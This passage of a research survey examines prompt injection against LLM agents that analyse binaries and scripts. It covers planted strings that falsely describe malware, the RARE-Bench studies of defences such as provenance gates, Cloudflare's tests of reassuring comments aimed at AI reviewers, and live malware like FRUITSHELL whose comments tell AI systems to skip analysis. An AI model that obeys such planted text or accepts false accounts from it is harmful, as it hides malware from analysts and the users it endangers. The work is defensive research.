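C++ should cause the fewest problems for the injected text, because its ordinary strings can take the same form as in C. The main difference is in the surrounding code, which often looks up which function to call in a table at run time, making it harder to see what calls what. The release notes for Ghidra (2026) describe a new script that links such a call to its function when Ghidra can work out which one it is, and improvements to a script that recovers classes from type information left in the program. Where that information survives, class names can contradict a false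 account even after the author has stripped the function names.

In Go, the string itself may not reach the agent. Chambers (2022) explains in *earlyremoval, in the Conservatory, with the Wrench* that C marks the end of a string with a special character, while Go stores the string's length separately and puts many strings together in one block. Even a Go program that only prints "Hello world!" contains more than 1,500 strings from Go's supporting code. Ghidra could wrongly treat part of the block as a single string tens of thousands of characters long, far beyond the decompiler's 2,048-character limit. In one test program, the decompiler's processed output also left out the instructions that set up the string to be printed.

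Under those conditions, an injected text could arrive cut short, mixed with unrelated strings, or not at all. Later versions of Ghidra should show more of it, because Ghidra has since gained an analyser that finds and marks Go strings, and the 2026 release notes report better handling of some methods used to obscure Go programs. These improvements help the analyst, but they also make the attacker's text more likely to arrive intact.

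Rust also stores the length of a string separately. The release notes for Ghidra (2025) mention an analyser for Rust strings, and the 2026 version adopts code from Rust's official tool for decoding function names. An experiment on Go or Rust malware could therefore give different results if only the version of Ghidra changed. Go programs also usually keep a table of function names for error messages, which gives the agent more evidence against a false account than a stripped C program would.

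### More chances to notice, more reasons to skim

The best reason to expect the attack to fail on large programs is that hundreds of functions, the calls between them, the imports and the strings all provide evidence against a false account of the program. The attacker has to prevent or explain every conflict the agent notices, because taking even one seriously may be enough for the agent to reject the false account.

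This argument assumes that the agent examines the code, which takes more tokens in a larger program. In a study that Radey and colleagues cite, comparing different versions of programs used between 100 million and 500 million tokens per model for 104 binaries, or roughly one to five million per binary. Radey and colleagues consider this a best case because the researchers had already removed unchanged code. An agent may not even see a full list of functions. In a version of GhidraMCP on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the tool that lists function names returns 100 at a time by default. An agent that reads only the first batch from a program with 436 functions misses more than three quarters of the names.

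Radey and colleagues also warn that an agent may fixate on one region of a program and waste hours there. If the injected text is in that region, the agent may never reach the evidence against it, and if the text is elsewhere, the agent may never read it. Results should therefore vary more between runs on large programs than on small ones.

Summaries may make an early mistake harder to correct. Chawla and Prasad suggest having a model summarise a long program in chunks and carry the context forward, partly because models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs. If the summary of one chunk repeats an injected claim, later steps receive the claim without the code that disproves it, and the model would have to reread the original function to find the error. But a good summary could also remove the threat by recording what the function does and omitting the injected text.

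Reading more will not help an agent much if it doesn't understand what it reads. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that agents solving reverse-engineering puzzles often stalled at the stages that require comprehension, and that few of those runs succeeded with a larger budget. Noticing a contradiction requires the same kind of comprehension, so an agent with a larger budget may gather more evidence without becoming more suspicious.

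The two predictions differ most clearly when the limit on how much code the agent can read changes. If noticing contradictions matters more, false descriptions should succeed less often as the agent opens more of the relevant functions, and a larger program should be safer when the limit grows with it. If sampling and summarising matter more, attacks should succeed at least as often as programs grow under a fixed limit. Researchers who test larger programs without recording how much the agent read could find either pattern and attribute it to the wrong cause.

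## A benchmark with matched programs and several tools

Models misread even programs that nobody has tampered with, so planted text is only one possible cause when an agent misreports an attacked program. Santos-Grueiro's RARE-Bench, released in July 2026, separates these causes by comparing several builds of the same program. The name refers to "representation confusion", which happens when a tool extracts text from a binary correctly but the agent gives that text a role it should not have. The category includes planted strings like those of Crawford and colleagues, as well as text that contains no command.

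### Several builds of one program

The benchmark consists of harmless C programs compiled for Linux, such as configuration file parsers, data encoders and serial number checkers. Each program has a clean build, a control build with harmless extra content, and an adversarial build with extra content meant to cause one particular wrong decision.

For example, a program might read a configuration file and print the settings. Its adversarial build might contain text suggesting that it steals passwords, and its control build might contain similar text about something innocent. If the agent reports password theft only for the adversarial build, the planted text is the likely cause. If it reports theft for all three builds, the model is misreading the program. If it makes mistakes only on the control and adversarial builds, any extra text may be enough to confuse it.

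This comparison works only if the builds behave alike. Santos-Grueiro ran them on fixed inputs and compared their output, exit status and side effects. All 120 builds in the largest study passed, but they could still behave differently on inputs he didn't try. Adding text also makes the compiler rearrange other parts of the file. The altered builds differ from the clean ones in roughly 2,900 to 6,700 bytes, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole altered build as the tools display it, not just the added text.

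Some programs also have a positive control, a build that supplies proper evidence for the capability. Without this control, an agent that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

For each adversarial build, the benchmark specifies a target, which is a false claim or unwanted action, and the part of the answer where it would appear. An attack succeeds only if the answer affirms the target there. An agent that merely quotes the planted text, rejects it or calls it uncertain has not failed. Unclear answers count neither as successes for the attacker nor as safe responses. A fixed program scores the answers, with no language model as judge. A human reader labelled 120 answers without seeing the scores and agreed with the program in all 65 cases where both could decide whether the answer affirmed the target, but those were only 56% of the answers the reader could classify.

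### What counts as a failure

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes the following failures:

- **Obeying program text (authority confusion).** The agent treats text from the binary as if the analyst had written it, for example by proposing a tool call that the text asks for.
- **Counting program text as evidence (evidence confusion).** The agent accepts a claim about the program's behaviour because the program contains words to that effect.
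- **Storing program text as fact (tainted-state promotion).** The agent saves an unproven claim as an established finding, and later steps of the analysis rely on it.

Evidence confusion is closest to a false-description attack, because the agent reports behaviour that the program does not have. Authority confusion can serve other aims, such as stopping the analysis or triggering a harmful action.

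Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes an agent that treated text in real malware with appropriate caution. Project Ire, an agent that classifies suspicious programs without human help, examined a Windows backdoor that contained the name of a known hacking group. One function's name suggested that it worked with network drivers, but its code set the malware to start when the user logs on. The agent flagged the function's name as suspicious and did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic. It also did not attribute the program to the hacking group. Microsoft notes that the group's name could have been planted deliberately. This is a single case chosen by the agent's developer, so it shows that an agent can treat such text cautiously, but not how reliably.

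### The broad study

In the largest study, Santos-Grueiro tested four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) on three reverse-engineering tasks, using 120 builds of 30 programs. Each model received every build through four interfaces, which ranged from no protection to a combination of defences. Santos-Grueiro ran every test twice, for a total of 11,520 calls.

With no protection, the models affirmed the false target in 38 of 480 responses to adversarial builds (7.9%). Those 480 responses come from only 20 builds, each given to every model twice in each task.

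Some of these errors would have happened without an attack. In the 437 pairs where both the clean and the adversarial response gave a clear decision, the models affirmed the false target 35 times on the adversarial builds and 18 times on the clean ones. The difference is 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 9.6, so the result is compatible with no effect. Someone who tested only the adversarial builds would have seen an 8% success rate and might have attributed all of it to the attack.

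An experiment that counted every failed analysis as a successful attack would greatly overstate the effect of the attacker's message. Without protection, the models completed their tasks in 92% of runs on clean builds, 86% on adversarial builds and 79% on control builds. The harmless additions in the control builds therefore disrupted the work more than the hostile ones did.

Most of the apparent benefit of the interface with combined defences seems to come from extra mistakes on clean builds. In 374 cases with clear decisions under both interfaces, the shift from clean to adversarial builds was 8.6 points lower with the defences than without them (95% interval 3.0 to 15.6). In the transition counts for each interface, the models affirmed the false target in 9.9% of clean responses with the defences and 4.1% without protection. On adversarial builds, the rate was 6.0% with the defences and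 8.0% without. These rates imply that about three quarters of the gap comes from the additional mistakes on clean programs, which don't help an analyst.

One of the combined defences, a program that checked finished answers, changed none of the 28 answers that affirmed the false target. It checked the wrong part of 25 of them and did not check the relevant field in the other three.

Santos-Grueiro calls these results exploratory because he defined the exact targets after collecting the responses, but before analysing them. For the two later studies, he fixed the targets, prompts and analysis in advance.

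### Marking program text as data

The next study was a holdout test of two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 20 new programs kept separate from earlier development. The planted text was meant to make the model propose an unsafe tool action.

When the program's text was mixed in with the rest of the model's input, the models proposed the action in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and none of the 40 clean ones. The 95% interval for the difference is 75 to 97.5 percentage points, so the altered builds almost certainly caused the proposals.

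Santos-Grueiro then displayed the program's text as data, separate from the analyst's instructions. Unsafe proposals fell from 35 of 40 to 15 of 40. This is a large improvement for a change in presentation, but the models still followed the planted text more than a third of the time.

He handled the remaining proposals outside the model, using a check called Tool Authorization from RARE-Guard, the set of controls he tested alongside the benchmark. It compares each proposed tool call with a list of permitted operations and with what the analyst has allowed. The check blocked all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. This is less surprising than the models' behaviour, because a fixed rule that never treats program text as authorization will block such requests whenever it works as designed. The check also protects only against harmful actions, and a model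 may write a false report without using a forbidden tool.

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study of real malware, suggests that marking text also reduces the effect of false accounts, but again only in part. The researchers took malicious Windows programs and added a false, innocent account of what each program was. Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated 35 of the 50 original programs as malicious. With the false account added, it rated 30 of those 35 as benign. Text that instead told the model to give a benign verdict changed none of the 35 to benign.

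The researchers then told the model that an attacker controls a program's strings and metadata, and that it should verify any claims a program contains about itself. In a new comparison on the same 35 programs, benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 (43%) with these instructions. The similarity between this rate and the 15 of 40 in the holdout is probably a coincidence, since the models, attacks and outcomes all differ.

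A model that resists commands can still accept false evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted every command in this test but accepted most of the false accounts. The results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated none of the 35 altered programs benign, but they rated 25 and 15 of them, respectively, as less than malicious. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts, so these counts may include programs that the other models would have rated below malicious even without the alterations.

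The model in this experiment received the program's metadata, imported functions and strings, but no decompiled code. It could compare the false account with the list of imports, but not with what the code does. The result shows that false accounts can work on real malware in this restricted setting, but it provides little evidence about how an agent would perform as the amount of code grows.

In *MARS*, Choi (2026) marked program text as untrusted from the start. In one test, Choi inserted instruction-like text into the evidence extracted from 91 malicious programs and measured how often three models still raised an alert. When the models gave a verdict directly, the share of programs with an alert rose by 3.0 percentage points (95% interval −0.4 to 6.6). When the models listed claims and a fixed rule turned them into a verdict, the share fell by 1.5 points (−7.7 to 4.5). Both intervals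 include zero, so neither average shows a clear effect.

One model's results changed much more than the average suggests. Under the fixed rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 28 of its 44 original alerts, while Gemma4-31B lost 5 of 75 and GLM-5.2 lost none of 64. Since the overall change was small, roughly 29 other responses must have gained an alert.

Some of this movement is probably ordinary variation. In a separate test without injected text, Gemini 2.5 Flash's alert decision under the fixed rule was the same in all ten runs for only 20 of 30 Windows programs. Choi did not run the attack on unmarked text, so the experiment cannot show how much the marking helped.

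### Why the success rates differ so much

In the third study, Santos-Grueiro used actual output from three analysis tools: Ghidra, angr and r2pipe, a scripting interface to the reverse-engineering framework radare2. The study covered 16 new programs and used the same two models as the holdout. In one part, the model had two turns to propose a tool call, receive the result and write a report.

The planted text reached the model in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the planted action. Tool Authorization therefore had no planted action to refuse, so the zero result reflects how the models behaved under these conditions and doesn't measure the strength of the check.

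| Test | Programs and models | What counted as success for the attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad study, no protection | 20 adversarial builds, four models | Answer affirms the false target | 38 of 480 |
| Holdout, mixed text | 20 programs, two models | Model proposes an unsafe action | 35 of 40 |
| Holdout, text marked as data | Same programs and models | Model proposes an unsafe action | 15 of 40 |
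| Tool workflow | 16 programs, two models | Model proposes the planted action | 0 of 32 |

The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 32 sessions produced a success. Each program appears twice, once with each model, so the sessions may not be independent. Counting by program gives 0 successes in 16, and the upper limit of the exact 95% interval is about 21%. It would be about 11% if all 32 sessions were independent (arithmetic).

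Chance is still unlikely to explain the drop from 15 of 40 to 0 of 16. If the attack had a 37.5% chance of working on each program, it would fail on all 16 only about 1 time in 1,800. Some difference in conditions probably made the attack less effective.

What that was cannot be identified from this design, because the workflow used new programs, a different task and records from several tools all at once. The model could also choose only from a closed list of operations, which excluded direct shell commands and network addresses chosen by the attacker. The planted text may have stood out less among the tool records, or the restricted list may have made the unsafe action seem unavailable. Testing either explanation would require changing one condition at a time on the same programs.

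The broad study differs even more. It used four models and several tasks, and its targets included false claims as well as actions. Santos-Grueiro therefore reports the studies separately. An average of their success rates would not describe any system someone might use.

### How one string becomes three pieces of evidence

Analysts often use several tools because each makes different mistakes. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that can use angr, Ghidra and multiple decompilers. Agreement between tools is useful evidence that they have read the file correctly, but much weaker evidence that any claims in the file about itself are true.

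Suppose a planted string suggests a capability the program lacks, and the model supports that false claim by citing records of the string from Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. A rule that requires at least two suitable records for each claim (a threshold chosen only for illustration) will accept it, even though all three records come from the same string.

Santos-Grueiro tested this case by applying two rules to the same 32 report drafts, one from each model for each of the 16 programs. The Support Gate checks whether the cited records are of a suitable type and whether the program can reach the relevant code, then counts each record separately. It accepted the false claim in all 32 drafts. The Provenance Gate uses the same standard but first groups records that share an origin, and it accepted none of the false claims. Both rules accepted all 32 true claims in the positive controls.

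The drafts and citations were identical, so the grouping must explain the difference. A further check on the holdout data confirmed this when Santos-Grueiro removed the information about shared origins and the two rules made the same decision in all 384 cases.

Comparing locations in the program can miss a shared origin. In 16 of the 32 drafts, the tools pointed to the same location. In the other 16, they pointed to different locations, but the workflow had recorded that the records came from a common source. A rule that compared only locations accepted all 16 false claims in this second group. To reject them, the rule also had to follow the recorded derivations.

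The Provenance Gate can detect only the connections that the workflow recorded. If the tools' results reach the gate as plain text, it may have no reliable way to reconstruct where they came from. An attacker might also plant several related strings with no recorded common source, which the gate would count separately. A larger program has more places to put such strings, so grouping by origin may be less effective there than in these tests.

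Some errors also came from sources other than the planted claim. The Support Gate accepted the same false claim in 6 of 32 drafts on clean builds and 4 of 32 on control builds. Grouping corrected none of these errors, because shared origins did not cause them.

Using only one tool's records avoided the false corroboration. The Support Gate accepted none of the false claims in 48 drafts, 16 per tool, and in 47 of those drafts the model cited no record that could count towards the claim. However, the gate also rejected many true claims. It accepted all 16 with Ghidra, but only nine with r2pipe and five with angr. Combining the tools made true claims easier to support, but it also made false claims easier to believe. Santos-Grueiro could not establish why the models cited more records in the combined view, because the repetition, the tool labels and the prominence of the text changed together.

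Some working systems rely on the kind of agreement that this attack exploits. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a pipeline for analysing Mac malware in which four agents, each with its own reverse-engineering tool, check one another's findings. The agents are instructed to be sceptical and reject claims that their own tool does not support. In one run, these checks exposed a server address that one tool had garbled, and in another they removed a command that a decompiler had wrongly introduced.

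A planted string is a different problem because all four tools can extract it correctly, which gives the agents no reason to disagree. Each agent also sees the earlier agents' findings, so its judgement is not fully independent. The agents may still reject the string's claim if they examine the surrounding code. SentinelOne requires the final report to give an address for every claimed capability, which would at least let another program check whether several findings point to the same place.

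### When a claim enters the notes or the final report

A false claim can also persist in the notes an agent keeps during a long analysis. Santos-Grueiro tested one cycle of saving and retrieving a claim on eight programs with two models. In eight of the 16 cases, the model submitted the claim for storage as validated. The evidence checks downgraded all eight submissions, and the system stored every claim as an unproven hypothesis with a warning about its origin.

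When the models later retrieved the notes without new evidence, none requested an upgrade to the claim. This test therefore did not exercise the State Gate, the part of RARE-Guard that should refuse such upgrades. The system preserved the warning through one cycle, but a large program might require many rounds of summarising, which the test did not cover.

The final report was another weak point, because the model's free-text answer repeated the false claim in all 32 attacked cases, even after the Provenance Gate had rejected it. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by generating the report only from the structured claims and the status the gate had given each one. A defence that checks claims but lets the model write an unchecked summary would leave attackers their main way of misleading readers.

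### The cost of the controls

In the broad study, the combined defences slightly reduced task success compared with no protection, from 91.9% to 90.4% on clean builds and from 86.2% to 84.5% on adversarial builds. A simple warning in the prompt did slightly better than either, with 92.2% and 87.2%, so the more elaborate interface had no advantage on this measure.

The holdout used a stricter measure, under which a response passed only if it completed the task and made the right security decision. Across eight types of test that marked the program's text as data, 41% of responses passed with the Support Gate and 48% with the Provenance Gate. Grouping by origin helped, but more than half of the responses still failed the task, the security decision, or both.

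Legitimate requests also often ended in incomplete work. In the holdout, Tool Authorization permitted all 40 of the analyst's requests, but only eight responses completed the task. In the tool workflow, the system carried out the analyst's request in all 32 sessions, but only six ended with a correct final report, compared with 31 of 32 sessions on clean builds without that request. A system can therefore make every permission decision correctly and still produce a poor analysis. There was no matching run without Tool Authorization, so it is unclear whether the check caused the failures.

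Choi measured a larger loss of accuracy on 1,195 real Windows and Linux binaries. He compared models that gave a verdict directly with models that listed claims for a fixed rule to score. Direct verdicts were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate for all six models. His rule adds up weighted claims without grouping them by origin, so the figures do not apply directly to RARE-Guard. Still, they are a reason to measure accuracy on ordinary programs before adopting any defence that replaces the model's judgement with a scoring rule.

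### Synthetic programs and bounded tasks

Santos-Grueiro limits his conclusions to synthetic, harmless Linux programs and short, bounded tasks. The study does not cover open-ended agents, unrestricted tools, long-term memory, or how common these attacks are in real malware.

None of the three studies tests program size as a separate factor. In the evidence tests, the workflow gave the model the relevant records, so the benchmark does not show whether an agent would find the contradicting code in a large binary on its own.

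Real malware would make the tests more realistic but harder to control. Choi and colleagues designed their changes to leave the malware's behaviour intact, but did not run the altered programs to confirm it. Collections of real programs can also contain accidental clues to which programs are malicious. In Choi's collection, a simple classifier that used only the processor type each Windows program was built for reached 86.9% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malicious and harmless programs. A model could therefore score well with little analysis of what the programs do. Matched builds remove this clue, because every version of a program targets the same processor.

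## An experiment on real malicious scripts of different sizes

None of the experiments described so far compares attacks on small and large programs. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) makes this comparison on real malicious code, although the code is scripts rather than binaries. Cloudflare runs a large network that delivers and protects websites. Its Workers service lets customers run scripts on that network, and some customers use it for phishing or other abuse. In March 2026, the company's threat researchers found Workers scripts with comments meant to persuade AI reviewers that the code was harmless. They then measured how well such comments work.

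### One hundred scripts and seven models

The researchers collected 100 scripts that Cloudflare's production rules had blocked as malicious or abusive. About half were phishing scripts, and another third relayed internet traffic for other people. The rest hosted files or abused streaming. The researchers made 23 variants of each script, with between one and 1,000 false assurances of safety scattered through the code as comments. Seven models then judged each script malicious or benign.

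Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls to the models, or eight for each of the 2,300 files. It tested only seven models and does not explain the difference. It identifies them only as three "frontier" and four "non-frontier" models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same models or check whether a weak one is still in use. Cloudflare also sells the type of product it was studying, and it hosted the models on its own systems.

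An earlier round used extracts of about 2,000 tokens, with the comments in a single block at the top. The comments mostly backfired because many non-frontier models treated excessive assurances as a warning sign. The larger experiment gave each model as much of the script as it could process.

### What the comments changed

Without added comments, the models detected between 59% and 90% of the scripts. The model with the 90% rate was also the most vulnerable. With 20 comments, its rate fell to 67%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Of the other six, one fell by five percentage points, one did not change, and four rose by between three and ten points. Averaging the seven models' rates gives 68% without comments and 67% with 20.

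With 1,000 comments, the average rose to about 75%. Cloudflare attributes the increase to repetition, which made the comments conspicuous and served as evidence of fraud. One non-frontier model went from 65% on the original scripts to 91%. The most vulnerable model recovered only to 72%, so it did not regain most of what it had lost.

These rates leave out the garbled text and refusals that two of the frontier models sometimes returned at 1,000 comments or more. An automated system that waits for a clear verdict before blocking a script might then do nothing. The comments were meant to produce a benign verdict, but in these cases they worked more like an attack that stops the analysis.

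The corpus contained no harmless scripts, so all of these changes are hard to interpret. A model can detect more malicious scripts by recognising them better or by calling more scripts malicious in general. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows why this distinction matters. The study kept the code the same and changed what eight models were told about it, such as who had written it or what an earlier scan had concluded. Reassuring or alarming context changed the detection rate for vulnerable code and the false alarm rate by nearly the same amount. The models became more or less likely to flag code, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

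The most vulnerable model in Cloudflare's test may have flagged scripts too readily to begin with. It could process only 376 kilobytes of a script, the smallest limit of the seven models. Of the 100 scripts, 33 were larger than 3 MB, so it received at most about an eighth of each of those. Its detection rate of 90% still means that it flagged at least 23 of them, assuming nearly all of its answers were valid. Across all seven models, the detection rate for these 33 scripts was only 17.6%, which implies that the other six flagged roughly one in ten or fewer on average. The comments may therefore have made this model less likely to flag scripts when it had processed only a small part of them. This is a guess, because Cloudflare does not break down each model's results by file size.

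### Why the 53% figure is misleading

Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of each file the comments took up. Where comments made up less than 1% of the file, the models detected 53.3% of the scripts, compared with 67.3% of the originals. Above 25%, they detected 98% or more. The company concludes that the share of comments matters more than their number, and that false assurances work best when they are a tiny part of the file.

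File size could produce the same pattern even if the comments had no effect. Ten kilobytes of comments make up about 9% of the file when added to a 100 KB script, but only 0.3% when added to a 3 MB one, so small scripts leave the lowest group after a few comments while large ones stay in it. The models missed most large scripts anyway, so a group with more of them will have a lower detection rate.

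On the original scripts, the models detected 17.6% of files over 3 MB and about 91% of the rest. Files over 3 MB make up a third of the collection. If they supplied half of the answers in the lowest group and the comments had no effect, the detection rate there would be about 54%, calculated from these published figures.

Comparing the same scripts with and without comments avoids this problem, and the 14-point gap nearly disappears. The calculated average detection rate, weighted by the number of scripts of each size, was 66.8% with no comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20.

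### Large files and the floor effect

Size had a much larger effect than the comments. The models detected nearly every script under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB, with or without the comments.

This is easy to misread as evidence that the attack scales. Suppose a model detects 95% of small malicious files without injected text and 65% with it, while the rates for large files are 15% and 10%. The injection then adds 30 percentage points to the share of small files missed, but only five to the share of large files missed. Someone who tested only the injected files would see the share missed rise from 35% for small files to 90% for large ones, and might conclude that the injection works far better on large files.

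The useful quantity is the injection effect, which is the difference between the results for injected files and for clean files of the same size. For detection, this can be written as

*E*(*s*) = *D*clean(*s*) − *D*injected(*s*),

where *D* is the share of malicious files of size *s* that the model detects. A positive value means that the injected text hid some files, and a negative value means that it backfired. The table gives the effect for Cloudflare's scripts with 20 comments, calculated from the published rates.

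| File size | Scripts | Detected without comments | Detected with 20 comments | Injection effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% | −4.9 |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% | 7.2 |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% | −2.5 |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% | 5.3 |

The effect shows no steady trend across script sizes. The largest effect comes from a group of three scripts, so one unusual script could account for it. The two middle groups together contain only 13 scripts, so the table provides little evidence about scripts between 500 kilobytes and 3 MB.

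The result for the largest files is subject to a floor effect, because an injection can only hide files that the model would otherwise have detected. If a model already misses 85% of large files, an injection can raise the miss rate by at most 15 percentage points. The maximum possible increase was 17.6 points for Cloudflare's largest scripts and 94.1 points for its smallest.

The floor effect also makes the largest files a poor test of the attack. The models detected so few of them even without the comments that a small drop is poor evidence that the attack gets weaker with size. The comments lowered detection of these files by 5.3 points from 17.6%, a loss of about 30% of the detections. By that measure, the attack worked better on them than on the smallest files, where the comments increased detection. But the extra misses were only about a dozen answers, and many of them may have come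 from the one model that was unusually sensitive to comments.

A false-description attack has more room to show an effect on large files if researchers count a specific false report instead of missed detections. An agent that overlooks the malicious code in a large file has no particular reason to describe the decoy that Crawford and colleagues used. The rate of that false report on clean files should be close to zero at any size, so an injection could still raise it substantially.

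### Exhausted context or diluted attention

Cloudflare offers two possible explanations for the misses among large scripts. The file may be too long for the context window, so the model never receives the malicious part. Or the model may receive the whole file but give too little attention to a few malicious lines among thousands of harmless ones.

Both can result from bundling, a common step in web development that combines a program and the libraries it uses into one file. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei et al., 2026) reports that a bundle can be several megabytes long while the package's own code makes up only a small part. Obfuscation, which makes code deliberately hard to read, also makes programs longer. In one of the paper's examples, a standard tool expanded a one-line program from six tokens to 790.

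Cloudflare's data on the largest scripts do not show whether models missed malicious code because it was cut off or because harmless code surrounded it. The largest context window in the experiment held 2.8 MB, so every script over 3 MB lost some of its code before any model read it. The company says that models with this window still failed to find malicious code surrounded by harmless library code, but it gives no separate detection rate for files that fitted in full. Detection fell from 70% to 17.6% at about the size where no model could see a whole file, which suggests that missing code was the main problem. However, the larger scripts may also have differed in what they did, since Cloudflare did not test the same script at increasing sizes.

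A pilot study by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalTotal*, separates the two causes more clearly. They gave DeepSeek-V3 malicious projects in five programming languages, 50 per language, with no attack on the model. A quarter of the projects did not fit in the context window. Among the JavaScript projects that did fit, the model missed 16.3%, or seven of 43. When the researchers cut out the malicious code by hand and gave the model only that, it missed one of 50.

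This looks like diluted attention, since the model had received the whole project in all seven cases, but length alone does not explain the misses. The JavaScript projects were the shortest of the five groups, averaging about 1,100 lines. In the other four languages, the model missed only two of the 144 projects that fitted, even though most of those projects were longer (arithmetic). The hand-cut extracts also gave the model help it would not have in practice, because someone had already found the malicious code.

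Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, some of whom work at the security company Socket, measured the first cause on 512 large JavaScript files. Existing systems analysed 69.1% to 85.7% of the files, depending on the model and the scanning method. The researchers' tool decodes hidden code, separates bundled libraries and keeps mainly the parts that lead to sensitive operations. It raised the share of files analysed to at least 98.8% and reduced the rate of missed malicious files by up to 18.6 percentage points. An experiment should count skipped files separately from wrong verdicts, because a scanner that skips a file has not been affected by its contents.

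The position of the malicious code may also matter. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025), which covers more than 750 real vulnerabilities, found that well-known models tended to miss those near the end of long files. Cutting a file to fit the context window often removes its end, so truncation can produce the same pattern of misses. A larger window would solve only the truncation problem, and Chawla and Prasad warn that simply expanding the context brings prohibitive computing costs.

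### Other tests of misleading comments

Independent tests on source code that use misleading text fixed in advance agree with Cloudflare's average result. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and gave them to eight models with and without comments claiming that the code was safe. The share of missed flaws changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, depending on the model, and no change was statistically significant. Most of the programs had only 15 to 60 lines, so the models could easily read all of the code that contradicted the comments.

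Thornton also tried three more elaborate kinds of comments, but only on the first 30 programs. Detection rates were 2 to 11 points higher than on the full set of 100, almost entirely because the first 30 programs were easier. Without comments, the commercial models detected 98% of the flaws in those 30 and 90.5% in the other 70. Cloudflare's comparison by comment share has the same weakness, because it also compares different sets of programs.

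His results also show that counting only the flaws a model detected in the clean files, which would avoid the floor effect, can exaggerate the attack's effect. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, found 72 of the 100 flaws without the comments and missed 12 of those 72 with them, which would count as a 17% success rate for the attack. But with the comments it also found 11 flaws that it had missed before, so the net loss was one flaw. Much of this change is probably ordinary variation between runs. Running the model twice on the clean files would show how many detections disappear without any attack.

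Attacks that use information outside the code have worked much better. Shahriar and colleagues forged a report of an earlier scan and details about a code change, and the models then missed up to 97% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected. Telling the models to ignore such information did not stop the attack. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites another study, in which Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from working review systems by repeatedly refining the descriptions attached to code changes. Blunt, standard wording sometimes backfired in that study, much as it did in Cloudflare's.

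Thornton did not use any model's responses to revise his comments, and Cloudflare's researchers also added theirs by script. Their small average effects are therefore weak evidence about what an attacker who can keep trying could achieve. The attacks also differ in where the false information appears. An official-looking scan report may influence a model more than a comment inside the code it is judging.

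Liu and Gao tested false reports of this kind by giving models notes from a program-analysis tool about vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Some notes contained false assurances that a missing safety check was present, while control notes contained true statements about the same operations. The false assurances lowered detection by up to 19 percentage points compared with the true notes. False alarms about repaired functions never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

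This asymmetry matters for malware analysis because an attacker wants the model to believe the code is safe. It also complicates comparisons between models. Liu and Gao point out that if a model already flags almost every function, a false alarm can hardly raise that rate, so the model may appear resistant only because it is near the limit. They therefore measured how far each verdict moved towards the false claim, but they acknowledge that the result still depends on how much room there was to move in each direction.

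### From scripts to compiled programs

Size is probably a problem for compiled programs too. The small backdoor that Chawla and Prasad examined would, once decompiled, fill most of the largest window in Cloudflare's test. Library code that the compiler copies into a binary can also make the malicious part hard to find, as a bundle does in a script.

The results for comments carry over less well to binaries, because compilers remove comments, which is one of the defences that Cloudflare recommends. For source code, Thornton's results on stripping comments were mixed. Two models did better without comments, but DeepSeek Chat detected 89% of the flaws after stripping and 93% with the misleading comments left in. Thornton argues against stripping because of the DeepSeek Chat result, although by his own test a difference of this size could easily be chance. In binaries, the attacker's text is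 in strings and names that the analyst may need as evidence, so stripping it is rarely an option.

The models in Cloudflare's test also judged each script mostly in a single reading. They could not request another function or look up where the program used a suspicious string. An analysis agent can do both, so it may reach code that would be missing from a truncated file, though it may also stop before getting there. Cloudflare's 12% to 18% therefore cannot be used as an estimate for agents that work with a decompiler. Measuring the injection effect for those agents requires tests on clean and injected binaries of the same size.

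## Malware in circulation that addresses AI analysts

Cloudflare found misleading comments in live scripts, and other security companies have found similar text in malware dating back to January 2025. Some of this malware is complete and in use, unlike the test programs of Crawford and colleagues, so it shows what attackers attempt outside the laboratory. Most reports describe only the attacker's apparent aim, so it is much harder to learn whether the attempts succeed.

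### Five documented cases

The earliest case is FRUITSHELL, a simple script in PowerShell, a language built into Windows. It is a reverse shell, a program that connects a victim's computer to the attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on the victim's. Assured (2025) describes it as publicly available. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of Talos, Cisco's threat research group, traces the history of a two-line comment at the top of the file. In the comment, the script's author assures AI systems that the script needs no analysis and only generates prime numbers, but it contains no code that generates them.

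This comment combines a false description with an attempt to stop the analysis. Like the decoys of Crawford and colleagues, the description replaces the real behaviour with simple arithmetic. Unlike them, FRUITSHELL contains no fake code to support the description. A model that reads the whole script also reads the code that contradicts the comment. Because the file is so short, even a successful attack would provide little evidence about large programs.

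The Skynet prototype followed in June 2025, when someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many security products. Skynet is a compiled Windows program that looks for signs of a sandbox, reads files that include a private key for logging in to other machines, and sets up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. Check Point Research found it half-finished because it prepares resources that it never uses and prints the data it collects instead of sending it.

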